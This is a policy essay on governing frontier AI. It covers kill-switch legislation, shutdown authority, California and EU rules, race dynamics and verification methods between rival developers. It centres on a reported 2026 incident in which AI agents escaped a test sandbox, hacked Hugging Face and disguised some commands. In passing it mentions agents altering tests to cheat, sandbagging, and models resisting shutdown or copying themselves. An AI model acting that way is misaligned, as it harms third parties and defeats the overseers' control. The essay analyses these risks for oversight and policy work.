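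Anthropic's response is to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. The wait has little effect while each generation takes months, because staff and older models can keep working. It would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle to weeks. When each model has to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 such generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. The rule therefore limits runaway acceleration without requiring a measure of how capable any model is.

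OpenAI has drawn its line further out, at fully autonomous self-improvement. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it said that this was not happening and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. The words "fully autonomous" make this line weak, because a company in which AI does 95% of the research and people approve the rest would still be allowed, although its staff might no longer understand what they were approving. According to International Business Times, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring.

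Governments may add limits of their own. Late in 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Disclosure is easier to put into practice than a limit. A company that assigns every research job an identification number, as OpenAI does, could probably add up the computing power its agents use, though it might be tempted to mislabel some of those jobs.

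A limit would be harder to write. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it covers an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code, or only agents that design and run experiments on their own. They would also have to separate work that makes models more capable from work that makes them safer. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes, and Anthropic uses Claude to help replace outside software with more secure versions. A limit that treated all such work alike would slow the development of safeguards as well as models.

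## Who should be able to order a shutdown?

A developer can already turn off its own models, usually faster than anyone else could. Someone else also needs that power in case the developer misses a danger, disputes it or would rather finish the run. An outside assessor, a government regulator or a court could hold it. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Who orders the stop | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Openness to abuse |
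|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Seconds to minutes after staff decide | The best, since staff can see the code and the logs | Stopping costs it time and money | Low; the main danger is that it carries on |
| Outside assessor | Hours if it works inside the company, weeks if not | Good on whatever the company shows it | It needs the company's goodwill for access and future work | Moderate, especially if it also works for a rival |
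| Regulator | Hours to days | Depends on companies' reports and its own experts | The public will blame it for a disaster, and politicians control its budget | High, if politicians can direct it |
| Court | Days for an emergency ruling, months for a full case | Only what the two sides present | Judges gain little either way | Low, since judges hear both sides and give reasons |

OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and an agency is unlikely to learn of a problem that quickly. But OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, even though they had better information than any outsider, so a developer that knows about a problem and can act quickly may still not order a shutdown.

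An assessor has no training run of its own to protect, but it depends on AI companies for business. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. An assessor with the power to halt a run might lose all its other clients over one unpopular decision. It would risk less if it had to report its findings to a regulator, which would then decide whether to halt the run.

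A regulator can compel a company to act but may not know enough to choose the right action. The U.S. federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Courts are the most independent of the four, but they have to wait for somebody to bring a case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in mid-November, about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. A lawsuit like that can establish who was responsible, but it comes too late to stop an attack.

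A court could still approve a regulator's order before it takes effect, or review it afterwards. As with acting on an inconclusive capability test, the choice depends on how the harm of waiting compares with the harm of a needless stop, each weighted by its probability. How long the judge takes doesn't affect the choice, because a longer delay increases both harms in the same proportion.

Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency would do $20 million of damage an hour and that halting an internal training run costs $200,000 an hour. The regulator should then stop the run immediately if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the emergency is real. If the model is already a public product, and its customers would lose $20 million an hour without it, that threshold rises to 50%. An order that takes effect at once is therefore much easier to justify during development than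 after release.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A U.S. bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let a regulator order a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. Under his draft of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers only companies that operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. A covered company must also offer that technology to third parties, for instance as an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that operate or offer such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment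 and every year after that.

Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

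Four kinds of incident would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

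None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

Before ordering a stop, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that an incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would check this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

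The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft doesn't specify whether the court may suspend the order while it considers the case.

A company that violates the emergency provisions faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The $20 million maximum is more than 14 times the daily revenue of a company that has just reached the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A company earning $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so it could ignore an order and pay a fifth of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, which may matter more to a company of that size.

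The draft's emergency power has two weaknesses. The Secretary can't order a stop until an incident has occurred, even if one looks imminent. This may be early enough when the first sign is a model hiding something from its monitors, because concealment counts as an incident even if it does no damage. It would be too late for an attack that caused most of its harm at once. The draft also sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. A company that fixed the fault in the third week would have missed the 48-hour deadline and would depend on the Secretary choosing to withdraw the order.

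### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the bill

Lieu's draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in by three days, so the attack can't have prompted its wording. The attack is still a good test of the bill because OpenAI's agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing its models, one of which had not yet been released.

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company, since it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million from them. It is less clear whether the unreleased research model would be covered. OpenAI had not offered it to anyone, so the company's lawyers could argue that it falls outside a bill about technology that third parties can use. But the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which suggests that once one product brings a company under the law, its other large systems are covered too. The research model would then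 be covered if its development used more than $100 million of computing power. A company that trained an equally dangerous model but sold nothing would not be covered.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the incident happened "during internal cybersecurity evaluations". The agents were attempting set tasks that a program would score, which is structured testing in the ordinary sense. On this reading, the exclusion covers everything they did during the test, including the attack on another company.

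CISA's lawyers could reply that the test ended when the attack left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real conditions, whereas Hugging Face's servers were real and outside OpenAI's control. It would be odd for Congress to excuse a real attack because it began as an exercise. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. This presumably need not take place in a controlled environment, since that requirement is part of the definition of red-teaming. The literal wording therefore favours OpenAI, but the exclusion's apparent purpose favours CISA, so a court could decide either way.

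If the exclusion didn't apply, the attack would probably count as loss of control, because agents took over systems meant to contain them. Some agents also disguised their commands, but that would count as concealment only if it misled OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI denies that it did. The attack killed nobody, and neither company has reported damage close to $100 million.

Even with perfect wording, the Secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack while it was happening, because OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' role until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI then blocked the test itself. An order might have made OpenAI halt the research model sooner, and CISA's check afterwards might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI missed.

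Four amendments would bring development clearly within the bill:

- Cover any company that trains a model above the $100 million threshold, whether or not it sells access.
- Require the ability to stop training runs, tests and internal use, including every running copy of a checkpoint.
- Exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the environment that the developer set aside for it.
- Let the Secretary act when an incident is under way or imminent.

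The change to the testing exemption matters most. Drafters could borrow the definition of a "control incident" that CISA and two other federal agencies published on 16 October in voluntary guidance on training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The Hugging Face attack easily meets this definition. The definition excludes actions caused by an outside attacker who has tricked the agent, so a bill would need to cover those separately.

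A definition this broad would also include many minor escapes, and a government that ordered a shutdown for each one would soon lose support. Lawmakers could require companies to report all control incidents, but allow an emergency order only when the agents have reached someone else's systems or the developer can't show that it has stopped them.

### California's bill and the 2026 report

California's legislature passed a bill that covered development, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown, which included stopping the training itself. Developers would also have had to assess risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits, according to a later summary by the California State Assembly.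 The bill required the developer to describe when it would carry out a shutdown, but did not create an official who could order one at will.

Critics feared that SB 1047 would stifle innovation and open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recounts. In his veto letter, he accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing, but he wanted them to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, saw the working group he then proposed as a delaying tactic.

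In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but gives the state no power to order a shutdown. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found this pattern across American states, where the most ambitious AI bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

Two years after the veto, Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown requirement in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The order cited agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. In it, Newsom asked officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models that independent organisations would keep testing, and to consider placing those organisations inside AI companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that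 the order didn't itself require anyone to build a switch.

The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Its proposal would let officials order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. Unlike Lieu's draft, the proposal includes a power to act before harm occurs and a condition for ending the shutdown.

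The proposals also cover training. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, adds in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that companies' shutdown plans would include halting training runs and disabling agents, in coordination with cloud providers. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

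Under the plan, the developer acts first because it can move quickly, and the state steps in only if the developer can't or won't contain a grave danger. Licensed assessors would give the state their unredacted findings, which would provide the knowledge officials lack. To keep the assessors independent, the report suggests that officials consider assigning them to companies, and that the state be able to revoke their licences.

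California probably would not have ordered OpenAI to stop in July, since OpenAI acted on its own once it understood what had happened. A faster reporting rule might have helped more. Developers now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The report proposes cutting the 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI had discovered by 7 July that agents had taken over its package server. A 48-hour deadline would have required it to tell the state by 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, while a 15-day deadline would have given it until 22 July.

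This works only if the takeover counts as a reportable incident. Current law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. A takeover that hurt nobody would qualify only under the rule on deception, and OpenAI might have disputed that it did. Newsom's order therefore asked for a wider definition that would include the incidents companies had recently reported.

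The report's recommendations are not binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The European Union's powers

The European Union has had enforceable powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $36.5 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion, equal to 55 days of the largest penalty in Lieu's draft.

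These powers are designed for products. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, although the provider of a model already on sale must keep managing its risks. The Commission is therefore in a much stronger position to withdraw a released model than to halt the training of its successor. It also has to gather evidence and let the provider respond, so Article 93 suits a persistent danger better than an attack that lasts two days.

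### Objections to a government switch

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Two former officials told AP that staff at the federal testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics could affect the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. If the same office influenced both the evidence and the order, a company would have little protection until its case reached a judge.

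Rejecting the bill would not remove this danger, because the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June without any such law. A statute could at least require officials to state their grounds and let a court examine them. Lieu's draft goes partway by requiring a report to Congress after each order, but it sets no deadline. It also exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might never learn whether an order was justified. The power would be harder to misuse if part of the evidence had to come from an assessor that neither the company nor the White House chose.

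Opponents also argue that a sudden stop could harm organisations that have done nothing wrong, for example by interrupting a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks. Lieu's draft partly addresses this by having the Secretary consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions. Switching to an earlier version works only if that version doesn't have the same fault and customers have practised the switch. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure would also help, for example by favouring the suspension of one dangerous ability over a full shutdown.

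The objection is much weaker during development, when outsiders don't yet depend on the model. The main exception is a developer whose own monitors run on the model, because it would need replacement monitors that run on a different model.

Vague triggers are a harder problem. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. Lieu's definition of loss of control, for example, could cover a coding agent that cheats on a customer's task by altering the tests, because the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Models do this often, so the Secretary could find a covered incident at almost any company in almost any week.

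Supporters can reply that the action still has to be proportionate, and that a precise list would miss dangers nobody has foreseen. This makes a broad trigger acceptable for small measures such as suspending one account, which does little harm even if the grounds are weak. An order to shut down a whole model or training run needs a narrower trigger that an outsider can test, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers that the developer has failed to end within an hour. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that companies and officials need to know what evidence is required, who may act on it and whether anyone has rehearsed the shutdown.

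President Trump opposes all binding AI regulation. Events in 2026 offer some support for his position, since OpenAI halted training and withheld a finished model without a government order. Companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid a disaster, and they can change their procedures in days, while a statute written this year may fit next year's models badly. Newsom replies that leaving regulation to the companies allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". The events of 2026 also support his view, because OpenAI's most important stops came after its agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

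Trump's opposition makes a federal law difficult but not impossible. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counted at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that every Democrat voted for would still need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract such majorities, though he is less sure of this than of support for stronger export controls. Lieu's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. He would then have to reintroduce it, and could rewrite the exemption for testing.

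## Can red lines hold between rival companies and states?

A federal law would bind every developer in the United States but none in China, and a company's own red line binds only that company. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because it thought stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Governments can reason the same way about rival states.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers have each promised not to train models beyond a certain capability until they have better safeguards. If both keep the promise, or both break it, they stay level and gain 6 points each. If only one breaks it, that developer gains 10 points and the other gains nothing. But each developer that breaks its promise also adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would take 100 points from each of them, which lowers both scores by 2 points on average. These numbers are invented.

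| 2% risk from each racer | B keeps the line | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the line** | A 6, B 6 | A −2, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B −2 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps to the red line, A gets 8 points by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and −2 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 points each, although both would have got 6 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere promise from B doesn't solve it, because A would want to race even if it were certain B would keep its word.

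Now let the risk from each racer be 5%, with everything else unchanged.

| 5% risk from each racer | B keeps the line | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the line** | A 6, B 6 | A −5, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

A now prefers to keep the line if B does (a payoff of 6 against 5), but still prefers to race if B races (−4 against −5). This is an assurance game, in which each side will keep the line if it is sure enough that the other will.

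The general rule follows from what A gains by racing. Let c be the average loss that each racer causes to each side. Racing gains A 4 points if B keeps the line and saves it 6 points if B races, and either way it costs A c points. A should therefore always race if c is below 4, and never race if c is above 6. In between, A should keep the line if the probability that B will keep it is above

(6 − c) ÷ 2.

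At c = 5, A needs to think it more likely than not that B will hold back.

The game the rivals are in thus depends on how dangerous racing is, how much a lead is worth and how bad it is to fall behind. People in power disagree most about the danger. Amodei said last year that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that President Trump has consistently dismissed such fears. Someone who thinks the danger is small will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it is large will see an assurance game. An executive can also believe that AI is very dangerous and still race, if he thinks most of the danger comes from less careful rivals.

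Verification works differently in the two games. In the assurance game, A only has to learn that B is keeping the line, and nobody needs to punish anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating has to become unprofitable, and A can bring this about by threatening to race as soon as it catches B. If A catches B early enough to draw level, B gets 2 points instead of 8. With a probability v of early detection, cheating is worth

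8(1 − v) + 2v = 8 − 6v,

which is less than the 6 points for honesty once v is above one third. Inspectors could miss most violations and still deter them. But late detection doesn't count, because B may by then have a lead that A can't close. The threat is also a dangerous one, since carrying it out means that both sides race. Within one country, a regulator can fine the cheat instead, but no such authority stands above the United States and China.

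### Calls for a common line

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The lines would build on existing frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments, and would apply to all advanced AI providers. But the call doesn't bind any government, and it names no specific line, so two governments could endorse it and still disagree about what to forbid.

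The deadline is weeks away, and an agreement that includes the United States looks very unlikely. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Other governments could reach an agreement without him, but it would do little to restrict what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does in its American data centres.

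In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing the frontier. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to the letter and proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is a chief executive, so unlike the employees, he can make promises for his company. He proposed slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

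Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the essay, Anthropic committed to the first step, but no one committed to the other two. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

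On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary steps to an "early outline" of federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- Companies must assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it in-house, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
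- A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits models. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve its successors.
- Officials can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

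The last of these is a red line in the conditional sense, and it would cover development. Unlike a company's own threshold, it would bind all American frontier developers at once. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The payoff tables show the same weakness, since one racer spoils the result for both. But the outline has no force unless Congress acts on it, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

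### The White House accord

American developers do share one text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. It must also work with an independent outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

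The accord covers training, which many earlier promises did not. It also comes close to setting a red line on behaviour, since companies commit to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But it doesn't require a company to stop anything when a model does so. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

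The accord is voluntary, and it does little to reassure rivals because auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board. Google, for example, has no right under the accord to see OpenAI's audit. The text says that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

### The US–China dialogue

Four days before the accord, the White House announced after a summit in Washington that the United States and China had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month.

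In Shenzhen, the United States and China pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. President Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. Before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

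An exchange of views obliges neither government to restrict any model, and neither has promised the other that it will observe a red line. The channel could be more useful, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one before they could rely on it.

### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

Companies and states will resist inspections that reveal how they train their models. An inspector who learns one developer's best training methods could pass them to a rival, making the rival more dangerous. The inspection methods below reveal different amounts of information.

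| Method | What outsiders see | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | The number and location of chips, and how long they run | A large undeclared training run | Small or very efficient runs, and unregistered chips |
| Resident inspectors | Code, logs and staff, under rules of confidentiality | Skipped safety checks, or a run that differs from its description | Work at sites they don't know about |
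| Shared tests | A pass or a fail | A model above an agreed limit | A model that the developer never submits, or one that underperforms |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, when and who suffered | Failures of containment | Anything that nobody noticed or that the company hides |

Compute accounting reveals the least because a record of chip-hours shows how much work a company did without showing its methods. It is best at catching large runs. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. A secret cluster of 10,000 of them, working at 40% of that speed, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in

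10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

Inspectors who visited every six months would be there at least once during such a run, provided they knew the building existed. A run of 10^25 operations would take 29 days, and inspectors would have only about a one-in-six chance of visiting during it. The shorter run matters because developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of compute.

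Inspectors also need to know that the declared chips are doing the declared work. A developer can save regular checkpoints and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file. Later, the inspectors choose random stretches of the run and have the developer's own machines repeat them, to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. They would leave with a list of matches and mismatches. If 5% of the stretches concealed forbidden work, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95^60). Repeating a run exactly is difficult on thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that allowance.

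Shared tests can work in a similar way. A neutral body could supply sealed tests that run on the developer's premises and report only whether the model passed. A fingerprint of the weights would confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses. But the fingerprint would be out of date as soon as training resumed, and a dangerous model could still pass because of weak elicitation or sandbagging.

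Resident inspectors can find violations that no meter would show, such as a team ignoring its own safety case. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Resident inspection seems feasible between companies in one country, which can hire the same outside organisation. The United States and China seem much less likely to give each other's officials access to their source code. They might accept chip counts and sealed tests, perhaps carried out by inspectors from a third country.

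Incident reports place little burden on companies, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Victims can report some of the incidents that companies miss. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Using these methods together also makes detection more likely. If compute accounting, tests and incident reports each had an independent 15% chance of exposing a violation early, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39% (1 − 0.85³). In the prisoner's dilemma above, that would be enough to make the expected payoff from cheating lower than that from complying.

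### A shared emergency response

Verification is meant to stop a rival from crossing a red line. Governments also need a plan for a system that is already out of control and running in several countries.

China has built part of such a system at home. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese law handles an emergency in four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

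Zhang and colleagues find that these rules do too little before an emergency starts. They recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance which safeguards they will add at each capability threshold. For example, setting the threshold for biological weapons capability would belong to the prevention phase, and testing regularly for that capability would belong to the monitoring phase. Some Chinese organisations already work this way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework in 2025 with yellow lines, which call for extra protection and oversight, and red lines, which can trigger limits on further development or release.

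The proposal covers China's own preparedness, not a joint response with other states, but it would make one easier because officials who use similar thresholds and severity levels can understand each other quickly. Zhang and colleagues see the same structure emerging in the European Union and in American state laws. They also describe a September 2024 statement in which an international group of experts, including Andrew Yao, called on governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

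Existing reporting rules are too slow for a joint response. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while New York's law allows 72 hours. By comparison, OpenAI's agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours.

In a hypothetical case, agents escape from an American test and break into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials would see an attack on their power supply coming from American servers, and might well assume that the American government had ordered it. Through the new channel, American officials could tell them that it was an accident, list the addresses and passwords the agents used, and report when the developer had stopped the agents on its side. Chinese engineers could then block those addresses and look for programs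 the agents had left behind. Neither government would have to reveal any weights or code.

This requires people on both sides who can answer at any hour and have permission to share such details. It also requires some trust, since a state that had launched a deliberate attack could offer the same excuse. Prior exercises would help, as would evidence that the other side can check independently, such as the attack ending at the moment the developer reports having stopped it.

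### The case against common lines

The most common objection in Washington is that restraint would let China win. According to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. The payoff tables partly support this worry, because in both, a side that keeps the line while the other races gets the worst result.

Amodei shares part of the worry. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes denying China chips and remote access to data centres to widen the American lead, then using some of that lead for caution. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A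 six-week delay by one company could use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. If a law imposed the same delay on all American frontier companies, their order would not change, and the United States would give up between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

US controls on access to chips may make an agreement with China on red lines less likely. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. A country under such controls has more reason to see a proposed red line as another attempt to hold it back. A lead in AI also does not protect against a disaster caused by the leader's own model.

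Another objection is that the leading companies want rules to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so the incumbents would end up writing the rules. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the switch. Suspicion of the companies' motives is understandable. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation eleven days before the essay appeared, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

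Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The rules would still burden newcomers trying to catch up, which have less money for audits than the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce that burden by paying for the tests with public money. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed the rules. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, and is the reason to include court review and narrow triggers in any shutdown law.

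Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A finished model fits on a few drives, so sceptics about verification are right that it is easier to hide than a missile. Training may also become easier to hide. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a secret cluster that takes 290 days to train a model now would take about 145 days to train an equally capable one next year, and 73 the year after. An agreement would have to lower its compute limit at the same rate, and would eventually cover many ordinary data centres.

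Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and that a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that this also encourages them to copy the racing, which is not worth it if the practices fall far short of what is needed.

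A ban would be easier to explain than a series of thresholds, and it would remove the temptation to raise a limit whenever a company came close to it. But rivals would need the same assurance about each other for much longer. Under Amodei's plan, each side risks a delay of some months if the other cheats, whereas a side that kept to a permanent ban would have to be confident for decades that nobody was building the system in secret.
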